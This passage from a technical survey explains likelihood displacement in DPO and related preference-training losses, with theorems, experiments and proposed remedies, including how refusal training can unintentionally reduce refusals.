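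(1 − π_pref)‖W_pref‖² + π_dis‖W_dis‖² + (1 − π_pref + π_dis)‖h‖²

minus two terms that can outweigh them:

(1 − π_pref + π_dis)⟨W_pref, W_dis⟩ + Σ_z π_z⟨W_z, W_pref − W_dis⟩

The sum runs over all tokens except the labelled pair, and ‖W‖² is the squared length of a vector. In the example with "No" and "Never", the first line comes to 11.8 and the second to 14.9, so "No" starts to lose probability.

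The term ⟨W_pref, W_dis⟩ is large when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar unembeddings. This makes precise the informal idea in earlier work that displacement comes from pairs of similar responses. The sum over other tokens further lowers the preferred token's probability when likely alternatives have unembeddings that point in the direction h is moving.

A companion theorem identifies which tokens gain probability. Apart from a shift shared by all unlabelled tokens, the log-probability of token z changes in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_pref − W_dis⟩. Subtracting W_dis can cancel much of what the two labelled tokens have in common, leaving a direction that may have little to do with W_pref. Razin and colleagues often found this in real models. Since unembeddings partly encode meaning, probability can then move to tokens unrelated to the preferred one or opposite in meaning.

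The analysis covers any loss that depends on the model only through the log-odds of the pair, including DPO, IPO and the pairwise term of SLiC. It makes two large simplifications. It assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, whereas a real network computes all of them with the same weights. The theorems also describe only the direction of change at a given moment of training, with very small steps, not where training ends up.

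### One prompt and one pair of tokens

Razin and colleagues tested the idea in about the simplest setting a language model allows. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate with one token whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens. They repeated this with ten randomly chosen prompts. The table gives average probabilities at the start and at the point of the largest fall.

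| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

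The preferred token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 in probability, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of the harm. Llama had the largest drop in the table, 0.96, but the notable gains went to other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, so a user would hardly notice. Gemma's drop when it learned to prefer "No" to "Never" was much smaller, but it moved probability towards agreement.

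In all three models, tokens with a different meaning gained probability when the preferred and dispreferred tokens were close in meaning, as the theory suggests. Preferring "No" over "Never" contrasts two ways of giving the same answer, unlike preferring "Yes" over "No". The same thing can happen with refusals, since a pair often contains two ways of declining. A later section describes those results.

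Displacement also appeared when Razin and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and when they replaced DPO with IPO. But the prompts and answers were artificial, and the researchers do not claim that catastrophic displacement happens everywhere.

### From tokens to whole responses

Longer responses add another source of displacement. The model computes a separate hidden embedding at each position from the prompt and the tokens so far, but it uses the same unembeddings at every position. When training lowers the probability of a token in the dispreferred response, it changes these shared unembeddings. If the hidden embedding at that token's position resembles one at some position in the preferred response, the change can also lower the probability of the preferred token there.

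The theorem for whole responses adds up these effects over all pairs of positions. Inner products between the preferred and dispreferred responses' hidden embeddings usually push the preferred response down, and inner products within the preferred response usually push it up. Each product is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The coefficients were mostly positive in the three models and two datasets that Razin and colleagues checked.

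Replacing all the coefficients with 1 gives a simple score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨H_pref, H_dis⟩ − ‖H_pref‖²

Let H be the sum of a response's hidden embeddings over all its positions. The score is the dot product of H_pref and H_dis, the sums for the preferred and dispreferred responses, minus the squared length of H_pref. If H_pref is (3, 1) and H_dis is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H_dis is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts more displacement, meaning a larger drop in the preferred response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training.

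To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset with DPO, three times. In every model, ranking the subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses gained log-probability on the lowest-scoring pairs and lost a great deal on the highest-scoring ones. Tests with AlpacaFarm data and with IPO gave similar results.

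They repeated the procedure with two other similarity measures. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In almost all the subsets chosen with these measures, the preferred responses gained log-probability on average, and the few declines were small.

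CHES also depends on response length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. In the first example above, doubling H_dis to (8, 2) would raise the score from 3 to 16. The dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one in the highest-scoring pairs and shorter in the lowest-scoring pairs. Some of the score's predictive power on these subsets may therefore come from length. Dividing by the response lengths removes this bias, and Razin and colleagues use this normalized version to filter data in the refusal experiments.

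CHES predicts whether the preferred response's probability will fall, but not which responses will gain probability instead. The theory also has a formula for those gains, but its coefficients can have either sign for an arbitrary response, so developers can't yet use it to tell in advance whether displacement will be benign.

### When the win rate exceeds the implied one

A different theorem seems at first to rule out displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares each response's true win rate with its implied win rate. The true win rate is the probability that the response wins a comparison against the responses it is paired with in the data. The implied win rate is its average probability of winning under the model's current implicit rewards. According to the theorem, a DPO step raises a response's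 probability only if its true win rate is higher than the implied one, and lowers it if the true win rate is lower. The change is larger when the gap is larger.

In the gradient, each win pushes a response up by one minus the model's predicted chance of winning, and each loss pushes it down by that predicted chance. The net push is the number of wins minus the number the model predicted. Suppose A has won three of its four comparisons. A rises if the model predicts a win rate of 0.60 but falls if it predicts 0.85, even though A wins most of the time.

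This could explain some losses of probability in datasets with many comparisons per response, but it can't explain the usual case. Most preferred responses appear in only one pair, so their observed win rate is 1, while a softmax model's predicted rate is always below 1. The finite-dataset version of the theorem therefore implies that the probability of such a response rises at every step.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 64 prompts. When they took a single training step on one pair at a time, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as predicted. A light paraphrase of the preferred response also became more likely, while the probability of an unrelated response to the same prompt hardly changed. When they took one step on all the pairs together, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

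They attribute the difference partly to semantic spillover, in which an update on one pair also changes similar responses in other pairs. The theorem leaves this out because it covers only each response's direct effect on its own probability. In the theorem, unlabelled responses also keep their exact probabilities, which a softmax generally doesn't allow because probabilities must sum to one. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the direct effect on each response, and displacement as a sign that indirect effects have outweighed it.

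The single-pair results can be consistent with the one-prompt experiments, where training on a single pair was enough to lower the preferred token's probability. Kim and colleagues took one step on full responses, while Razin and colleagues followed short answers through a whole training run and recorded the largest fall. A preferred response could rise in probability at the first step and fall later.

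### Which causes are necessary

Researchers had earlier attributed displacement to several features of ordinary preference training, but it still occurred in the one-prompt experiments, which removed most of those features.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that it is not necessary | Evidence that it can still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Too little model capacity | Llama 3 8B showed displacement when it had only one pair to learn | None in these experiments |
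| Many training pairs | One pair was enough | Training on many pairs at once lowered responses that rose when trained alone |
| Responses of several tokens | Single tokens were enough | Similar hidden embeddings add to the fall |
| Earlier supervised fine-tuning | Models without it also showed displacement | Longer fine-tuning made later falls larger |
| Few edits between the two responses | Edit distance did not predict displacement on standard datasets | Controlled tests in earlier work found an effect |

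Similarly, squeezing is a real effect of pushing an output down, but it isn't necessary for the preferred response to lose probability. The distributions that Ren and Sutherland measured did become more peaked, as squeezing would make them. But in the single-token case, the upward push offsets squeezing, and the preferred token still lost probability. For long responses, squeezing and similar embeddings could both lower the preferred response's probability, and none of these experiments measures how much each contributes.

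Razin and colleagues also show how additional pairs can make displacement worse, even if they don't contradict one another. Suppose one prompt has the label "No" over "Never" and a second, similar prompt has the label "Yes" over "Sure". Training on the second prompt changes the unembeddings of "Yes" and "Sure", which the first prompt uses too. The effect on "No" at the first prompt is proportional to

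(π("Sure") − π("Yes")) · ⟨h₁, h₂⟩

where the probabilities are those at the first prompt, and h₁ and h₂ are the two prompts' hidden embeddings. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.28 there and "Sure" 0.02, the first factor is −0.26, and "No" loses probability whenever the inner product is positive. If the second label were "Yes" over "No", a direct contradiction, the factor would include a further −1. With "No" at 0.62, it would come to −0.66.

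## Ways to keep the preferred response probable

Each pairwise update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the dispreferred response's down. Displacement occurs when the downward push also lowers the preferred response's probability, by more than the upward push raises it. Most remedies change the balance between the two pushes. Others change which responses go into the pairs.

### The balance between two pushes

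Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that many preference losses differ only in how strongly they apply each push. If a loss depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of the two responses, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

d⁺g⁺ − d⁻g⁻

g⁺ is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, and g⁻ is the gradient of the dispreferred response's. The model and the data determine these gradients, and the loss determines the weights d⁺ and d⁻. Chen and colleagues call this separation the incentive-score decomposition. In DPO, both weights are βσ(−m), where m is the margin.

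For very small steps, the two log-probabilities change at these rates:

preferred: d⁺‖g⁺‖² − d⁻⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

dispreferred: d⁺⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − d⁻‖g⁻‖²

If the inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is negative, the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls whatever the positive weights are. That is the case for A and C in the five-output example with independent logits, where the inner product is −0.275. In language models, Chen and colleagues find that it is usually positive. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When ρ is positive, the preferred response holds or gains probability while the dispreferred one holds or loses it exactly when

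ρ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖ ≤ d⁺ / d⁻ ≤ ‖g⁻‖ / (ρ‖g⁺‖)

Both responses become less probable below a range called the disentanglement band and more probable above it. The band narrows as the responses' gradients become more alike.

DPO's ratio of weights is always 1, so on a single pair it lowers the preferred response's probability only if ρ‖g⁻‖ exceeds ‖g⁺‖, which requires the dispreferred response to have the longer gradient. In the earlier example with "No" preferred to "Never", where only the hidden embedding moved, ρ is 0.87 and the dispreferred gradient is 2.17 times as long as the preferred one. The band therefore runs from 1.9 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is below this band, so both words lost probability and "Yes" gained. With a ratio of 2.2, a small step would raise "No" and lower both "Never" and "Yes".

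The condition applies to one pair at one moment and leaves out the effects of updates on other pairs, but it suggests a direct remedy. Chen and colleagues rescale the two weights during training so that their ratio stays near ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. They estimate the gradient lengths from the model's last layers, which adds little training time. With this "reward calibration", DPO on Pythia 2.8B more often kept the preferred response's probability from falling.

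On benchmarks, calibration seems to help mainly when training would otherwise fail. On Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's average over six tests from 24.3 to 36.4, and that of another method, DDRO, from 16.5 to 36.3. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models had identical scores on three of the tests, which suggests that both training runs had broken down. Calibration changed the other five methods' averages by less than 0.4 points, and uncalibrated SimPO already scored 36.4.

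Some losses make the weights asymmetric from the start. In the loss that Chen and colleagues call DIL-BCE, the upward weight depends only on how far the preferred response has moved from the reference model, and the downward weight depends only on how far the dispreferred response has moved. DIL-BCE's ratio usually stayed inside the band. DDRO also has separate weights, but its ratio left the band on Pythia 2.8B, so separate weights are not enough to keep the ratio inside it.

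Sharpness-aware minimization, a general training technique, can reduce the squeezing effect without changing the loss. Before each update, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. In the five-output example, the earlier step of size 2 that pushed E down raised A's probability from 0.30 to 0.370. With a preliminary move of length 0.5 in the logits, a step of the same size would raise it to 0.362.

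### Supporting the preferred response

The simplest way to raise d⁺ is to add the preferred response's negative log-likelihood to the DPO loss, multiplied by a coefficient α. The upward weight becomes βσ(−m) + α, while the downward weight stays the same. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own upward push, and its share grows as σ(−m) shrinks. With a large α, the model mostly learns to imitate the preferred response and can move far from the reference.

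DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives support only when the preferred response needs it. Writing R for a response's implicit reward, β log(π / π_ref), its loss is

−log σ(R_pref − R_dis − λ · max(0, −R_pref))

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as probable as under the reference model. Once its probability falls below that level, the weight on raising it becomes 1 + λ times the weight on lowering the probability of the rejected response.

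Cho and colleagues object that the dispreferred response can still dominate this loss. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 1, and training has halved A's probability to 0.15, so the penalty is only 0.69. If C's probability has fallen from 0.20 to one in a million, its implicit reward is −12.2, and the loss is nearly zero despite the penalty.

### Limiting the downward push

Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the dispreferred response. It replaces that response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture of the trained model and the reference model:

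π_mix(dispreferred | x) = λ · π(dispreferred | x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(dispreferred | x)

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so once the dispreferred response is improbable, only raising the probability of the preferred one can reduce the loss much further. The ratio of the preferred response's weight to the dispreferred response's starts at 1/λ, which is 2 at the recommended λ of 0.5, and reaches 11 when the dispreferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability.

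This also sets a floor under the preferred response. For a single pair, the loss starts at log 2. If it never rises above that, the ratio π(preferred | x) / π_mix(dispreferred | x) must be at least as high as the original odds. Since the mixture is at least (1 − λ) · π_ref(dispreferred | x), it follows that

π(preferred | x) ≥ (1 − λ) · π_ref(preferred | x)

At λ = 0.5, A's probability could still fall from 0.30 to 0.15, so the guarantee is weak. But Cho and colleagues prove that, with one pair, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has a probability of 1. That is strict rejecting, so B would disappear along with the bad outputs if training continued long enough.

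Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(R_pref − f · R_dis)

The ratio of the weights is then 1/f throughout training. The "No" over "Never" example would need an f between 0.40 and 0.53.

The next table compares these losses on three models that all rank A above C. The first raises A's probability, the second lowers the probability of both responses, and the third halves A's probability but reduces C's to almost zero. The settings are β = 1, α = 1, λ = 1 for DPO-Positive, λ = 0.5 for Bounded-DPO and f = 0.75.

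| Loss | Ratio of weights at the start | Loss at the start | A 0.45, C 0.10 | A 0.09, C 0.02 | A 0.15, C 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 3 | 1.90 | 1.09 | 2.70 | 1.90 |
| DPO-Positive | 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Bounded-DPO | 2 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| DPO-Shift | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

DPO gives the first two models the same loss, whereas every remedy gives the first a lower loss than the second. Only the likelihood term and Bounded-DPO keep the third model's loss from dropping to almost zero. None of the losses depends on how the remaining probability is split among B, D and E, so the table would be the same whether it went to good outputs or bad ones.

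### Results for these methods

Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback to see how each method changes the probabilities of the labelled responses. DPO lowered the probability of both responses. DPO with a likelihood term, DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO all raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the dispreferred one. The likelihood term pushed the preferred response's probability towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference, while DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO kept it close.

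They then trained models on full datasets and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, and on GSM8K math problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

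Bounded-DPO scored highest in each column, but by only 0.7 to 0.9 points. Each score comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. At least these benchmarks don't rely on a language model to judge the responses.

Yang and colleagues report an explicit trade-off for DPO-Shift. After one small step, they compare the preferred response's log-probability, and a smoothed version of reward accuracy, with what DPO would have produced. Up to positive factors, the differences for a pair are

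preferred log-probability: (1 − f) · ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

reward accuracy: (1 − f) · (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

A lower f therefore helps the preferred response when the gradients point in similar directions, but usually makes the model worse at separating the pair. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback test pairs, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. In training runs with f from 0.5 to 0.95, reward accuracy likewise rose with f while the preferred responses became less probable. At f = 1.05, which strengthens the downward push, the model soon produced unreadable text.

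The benefit for the model's answers is less clear. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored out of ten, Llama 3 8B got 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed f beat DPO's 6.88, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04.

DPO-Shift had a much lower perplexity on the preferred test responses, 4.5 against 19.0, so it gave their tokens an average probability of about 0.22 instead of 0.05. The method is designed to raise that probability, so this confirms that it works as intended but not that its answers are better. DPO-Shift's answers also won a comparison judged by a Llama model when f was close to 1. However, the judgement was based partly on how close each answer was to the dataset's preferred response, which favours a method that protects preferred responses.

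### A floor under the tokens of the dispreferred response

A dispreferred response is often fluent and partly correct, so pushing down all its tokens can damage ordinary language. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add a term that resists this. For each token t in the dispreferred response, they penalize

λ · softplus(−log π(t) − δ)^p, where softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u))

The settings are λ = 0.1, δ = 1.25 and p = 2.5. The penalty is small for probable tokens and grows quickly for tokens with probabilities well below exp(−1.25), or about 0.29. The full loss also contains a likelihood term for the preferred response and a margin term that stops applying once the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses differ by 1.5.

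At these settings, the penalty's upward push on a token is about 0.01 when the token's probability is 0.9, 0.07 at 0.29 and 1.5 at 0.01. The margin term's downward push is at most about 1.2 on the same scale, so the loss raises the probability of any token in the dispreferred response that has become very improbable. This protects useful words, but it works against a developer who wants to eliminate a harmful response, because the floor applies to harmful content as well as grammar.

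Afanasyev and Iov trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. SLIME beat DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench for all three, scoring 5.49 against DPO's 4.92 on Llama 3.2 3B and 6.15 against 5.15 on Gemma 3 4B. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts that also uses an automatic judge, DPO beat SLIME on Llama, 11.1 to 9.7. Qwen 3 4B scored 5.93 on MT-Bench after SLIME, slightly below its 5.95 before any of this training.

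On Gemma, removing only the likelihood term from the loss lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, and removing only the floor lowered it to 5.74. The evidence for the floor is weaker than that drop suggests, because keeping the floor but changing p from 2.5 to 3 lowered the score more, to 5.66. The likelihood term had the largest effect of any component, as one would expect if protecting the preferred response matters most.

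### Restoring the regularizer over all outputs

All these losses leave the unlabelled outputs out. PRO, the method from Guo and colleagues mentioned earlier, brings them back in. It rests on a decomposition theorem: if responses come from a distribution μ, the DPO loss averaged over all possible pairs has the same gradient as

−β E[s(y) · log π(y | x)] + ½ E[KL(½ ‖ σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)))]

The score s(y) is the average chance that y beats another response drawn from μ, minus one half. The KL term compares a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)). It is zero when the two responses have equal implicit rewards and grows with the gap between those rewards.

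The proof uses the identity −log σ(−t) = −log σ(t) + t. If the first response in a pair wins with probability p and its implicit reward is higher by t, the expected loss is the average of −log σ(t) and −log σ(−t), minus (p − ½)t. The average equals the KL term plus log 2 and doesn't depend on which response wins. Averaging the remaining term, −(p − ½)t, over all opposing responses gives the score term.

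To avoid likelihood underdetermination, PRO extends the second term from the labelled pairs to all outputs. It treats the unlabelled outputs as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so training needs no further samples. For pairwise labels and a particular regularization strength, the loss is equivalent to DPO with extra pairs in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response.

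In the five-output example, the hyper response contains B, D and E and starts with a probability of 0.50. If it gets half the weight in the regularizer and β = 1, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.45, C 0.10 and the hyper response 0.44. A single label now produces a finite margin and a definite probability for A. But unlike the complete regularizer, the loss doesn't determine how the 0.44 is divided among B, D and E.

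This limitation is more serious for long texts. Two labelled responses of 100 tokens have a combined probability of almost zero under any ordinary model, so the hyper response has a probability of nearly 1. The ties hold each labelled response near its reference probability, but they do little to stop one bad unlabelled response from gaining most of the probability. Guo and colleagues argue that this risk is modest because most unlabelled responses start with extremely low probabilities.

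They tested PRO on Pythia 6.9B with human preference data. DPO's responses grew sharply longer during training while its win rate fell, whereas PRO kept both steady. With KTO, the average length doubled from 114 to 236. A second experiment trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over several values of β:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench | IFEval |
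|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
| NCA | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO with pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO with single labels | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

Automatic judges produced the scores in the first two columns and the win rates on Pythia. IFEval, which doesn't use an automatic judge, shows the largest gain over DPO. On ARC, a set of science questions, DPO scored slightly higher than PRO with pairs (61.8 against 61.3).

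The strength of the regularizer mattered most when one kind of label was scarce. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable responses, PRO with its initial settings had a win rate of 5.6% and produced meaningless repetition. Making the regularizer seven times stronger than the weakest setting in their sweep raised the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset.

### Choosing the responses in each pair

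Developers can also prevent displacement by changing the data. They can filter out pairs with high CHES scores. Based on their account of squeezing, Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before running DPO. This makes the dispreferred responses more probable, so lowering their probability later distorts the rest of the distribution less. Automatic judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning.

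Training on responses sampled from the model itself, known as on-policy data, should help for the same reason. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of building pairs for the same 32,000 prompts, training Llama 3 8B Instruct on each with several losses. Accuracy was measured on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. With the best loss for each dataset, accuracy rose by 4.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of the model's own answers and by 2.7 points when the answers came from other models.

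The largest gain, 7.7 points, came from pairs whose preferred response was GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the model's own answer. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer instead, no pairwise loss improved on the original model. Both kinds of preferred response came from the stronger model, so the gain probably depended on how closely the two responses in a pair matched. A pairwise loss also learns irrelevant differences between the responses, and a light revision introduces fewer of these than a new answer does.

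In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about the model's own responses. They study distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. They first trained Qwen 2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate correct answers from the teacher. They then applied DPO, with further correct teacher answers as the preferred responses and incorrect answers as the rejected ones. For each student, they varied only the source of the incorrect answers.

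In code generation, students trained on a smaller model's failures beat the same students trained on their own failures in all 18 pairings of student and smaller model. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the success rate on test problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from 0 to 100%. Failures from smaller models also gave better results in mathematics. These measurements are unusually good because programs and answer checkers scored the results, and the largest students far exceed the 7 or 8 billion parameters typical of this research.

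Cai and colleagues propose that a good dispreferred response resembles the task but is not too probable under the student. To test the second part, they generated several incorrect answers per prompt and selected either more or less probable ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the less probable answers gave a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more probable ones. In other tests, incorrect programs worked better than gibberish of the same length even when they were paired with the wrong prompts or had their tokens shuffled.

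This fits the condition on the two weights if unlikely failures share less of their gradient with the correct answer. But it conflicts with the advice from the squeezing effect, which is worse when the dispreferred response is improbable. One possible explanation is that squeezing moves probability towards the student's most likely output, which may often be correct if the student has already imitated correct answers. Cai and colleagues' main comparison measures success rates, so it doesn't show whether smaller sources also keep the preferred response probable.

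### Whether the preferred response should gain

Nearly all these remedies assume that the preferred response should become more probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that this assumption is right only if the preferred response is better than what the model already writes. About 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from models that rank below Llama 3 8B Instruct, so making those responses more probable could make Llama 3 8B Instruct worse.

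Their anchored preference optimization has one loss for each situation. The first, APO-zero, raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one:

−σ(R_pref) + σ(R_dis)

The second, APO-down, is meant for a model that is already better than both:

σ(R_pref) − σ(R_pref − R_dis)

At the start of training, the gradients of APO-down's two terms cancel for the preferred response, so the loss only lowers the probability of the dispreferred one. As the margin between the responses widens, the second term's gradient shrinks and the first term begins to lower the preferred response's probability too. APO-down is therefore designed to make the preferred response outrank the dispreferred one while reducing the probability of both.

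The table shows the change in MixEval-Hard accuracy in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the best of 18 checkpoints, and the number in brackets is the average over all of them.

| Source of the preferred response | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | +1.1 (−0.7) | +0.8 (−2.0) | +2.7 (+0.6) |
| The model itself | +4.0 (+0.6) | +4.7 (0.0) | +3.7 (+1.6) |
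| GPT-4 Turbo, revising the model's answer | +0.6 (−1.7) | +7.7 (+2.9) | −1.1 (−5.2) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, writing a new answer | −5.0 (−6.9) | −1.7 (−2.7) | −6.5 (−12.5) |

The first and third rows support the argument. Lowering the probability of both responses worked best when most preferred responses came from weaker models, and raising the probability of the preferred one worked best when a stronger model had improved it. The second row is mixed because APO-zero had the higher peak and APO-down the higher average. The peaks are also inflated because the best checkpoint was chosen using the same benchmark. All the results are for one 8-billion-parameter model.

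*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi et al., 2024) found that giving preferred responses a higher likelihood, or a wider margin over rejected ones, did not necessarily improve a model's performance and could reduce it. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower likelihood went with more varied outputs and better generalization. Cho and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their small training run, the likelihood term brought the probability of preferred responses closest to 1, but in the GSM8K comparison, the model trained with that term scored below the one trained with plain DPO.

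The downward push may also be useful in itself. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined the two halves of DPO's update separately, using Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 3 1.7B trained on UltraFeedback. They took each fully trained model's responses to new prompts, went back to earlier checkpoints, and calculated whether each half of the update made those responses more or less likely.

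On Pythia, the upward push accounted for most of the model's change on prompts like those in training. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward push moved the model towards its final responses early in training, while the downward push moved it away. Later the roles reversed. Wang and colleagues then tried removing the push that was moving the model away from its final responses, which was the downward push early in training and the upward push late in training. Both changes lowered the win rate. They conclude that, at each stage, the opposing push restrains the leading one, though the evidence comes from an automatic judge and two small models.

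They also tried gradually shifting the balance from the upward push early in training to the downward push later. This raised the average AlpacaEval win rate over three runs for both small models and for Llama 3 8B. The gain seems to conflict with the removal experiment, because the schedule also weakens the downward push early and the upward push late. A gradual shift may keep enough of the restraining half to avoid the harm from removing it entirely.

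## Effects on refusals

The case for rejecting is clearest with harmful requests, because one harmful answer can do damage however many refusals come before it. Suppose a model answers a harmful request 1% of the time and refuses otherwise. Refusing is 99 times as likely as answering, which satisfies the goal of outranking. But the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the model could give a harmful answer only about 0.01% of the time.

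Outranking also compares a refusal with each harmful answer separately, but the risk depends on their combined probability. As in the earlier example with 90 wrong answers, a refusal can outrank every harmful answer and still be less likely than all of them combined.

Average refusal rates can hide how often a model is inconsistent. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO on 4,410 pairs to teach several models to refuse harmful requests involving external tools. Most of the models improved, but their mean refusal rates averaged 3.83 times their "strict" refusal rates. This gap would arise if the strict rate counts only requests a model refuses every time.

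### Refusal training that reduced refusals

DPO can make a model refuse less often even when the training is meant only to make it refuse. Razin and colleagues showed this with SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts. They dropped 15 prompts that lacked a suitable human-labelled response, then used about 370 of the rest for training and 65 for testing. The two models they trained, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, already refused most of the prompts.

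Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a compliant answer. If both responses were the same type, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO for one pass through its own pairs, with β = 0.1.

On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar.

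The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most of the training therefore taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like the earlier experiment with "No" and "Never". One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses were short refusals that offered to help with something else, but after training it wrote the email.

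Breaking ties at random had a similar effect, so how the reward model scores refusals doesn't explain the result. The problem isn't specific to DPO either, because refusal rates also fell with IPO.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the drop. The first added a fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of the preferred response. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs, each with a refusal and a compliant answer that humans had labelled. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores on CHES, the measure of embedding similarity that predicts displacement.

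The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses in training.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, and by more than with the fine-tuning term |

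Filtering the data raised refusal rates even though the preferred refusals became much less probable. The probability they lost must have gone largely to other refusals. This displacement is benign because the total probability of refusing matters more for safety than the probability of any one refusal. The fine-tuning term protected the probability of the preferred refusals but raised refusal rates by less.

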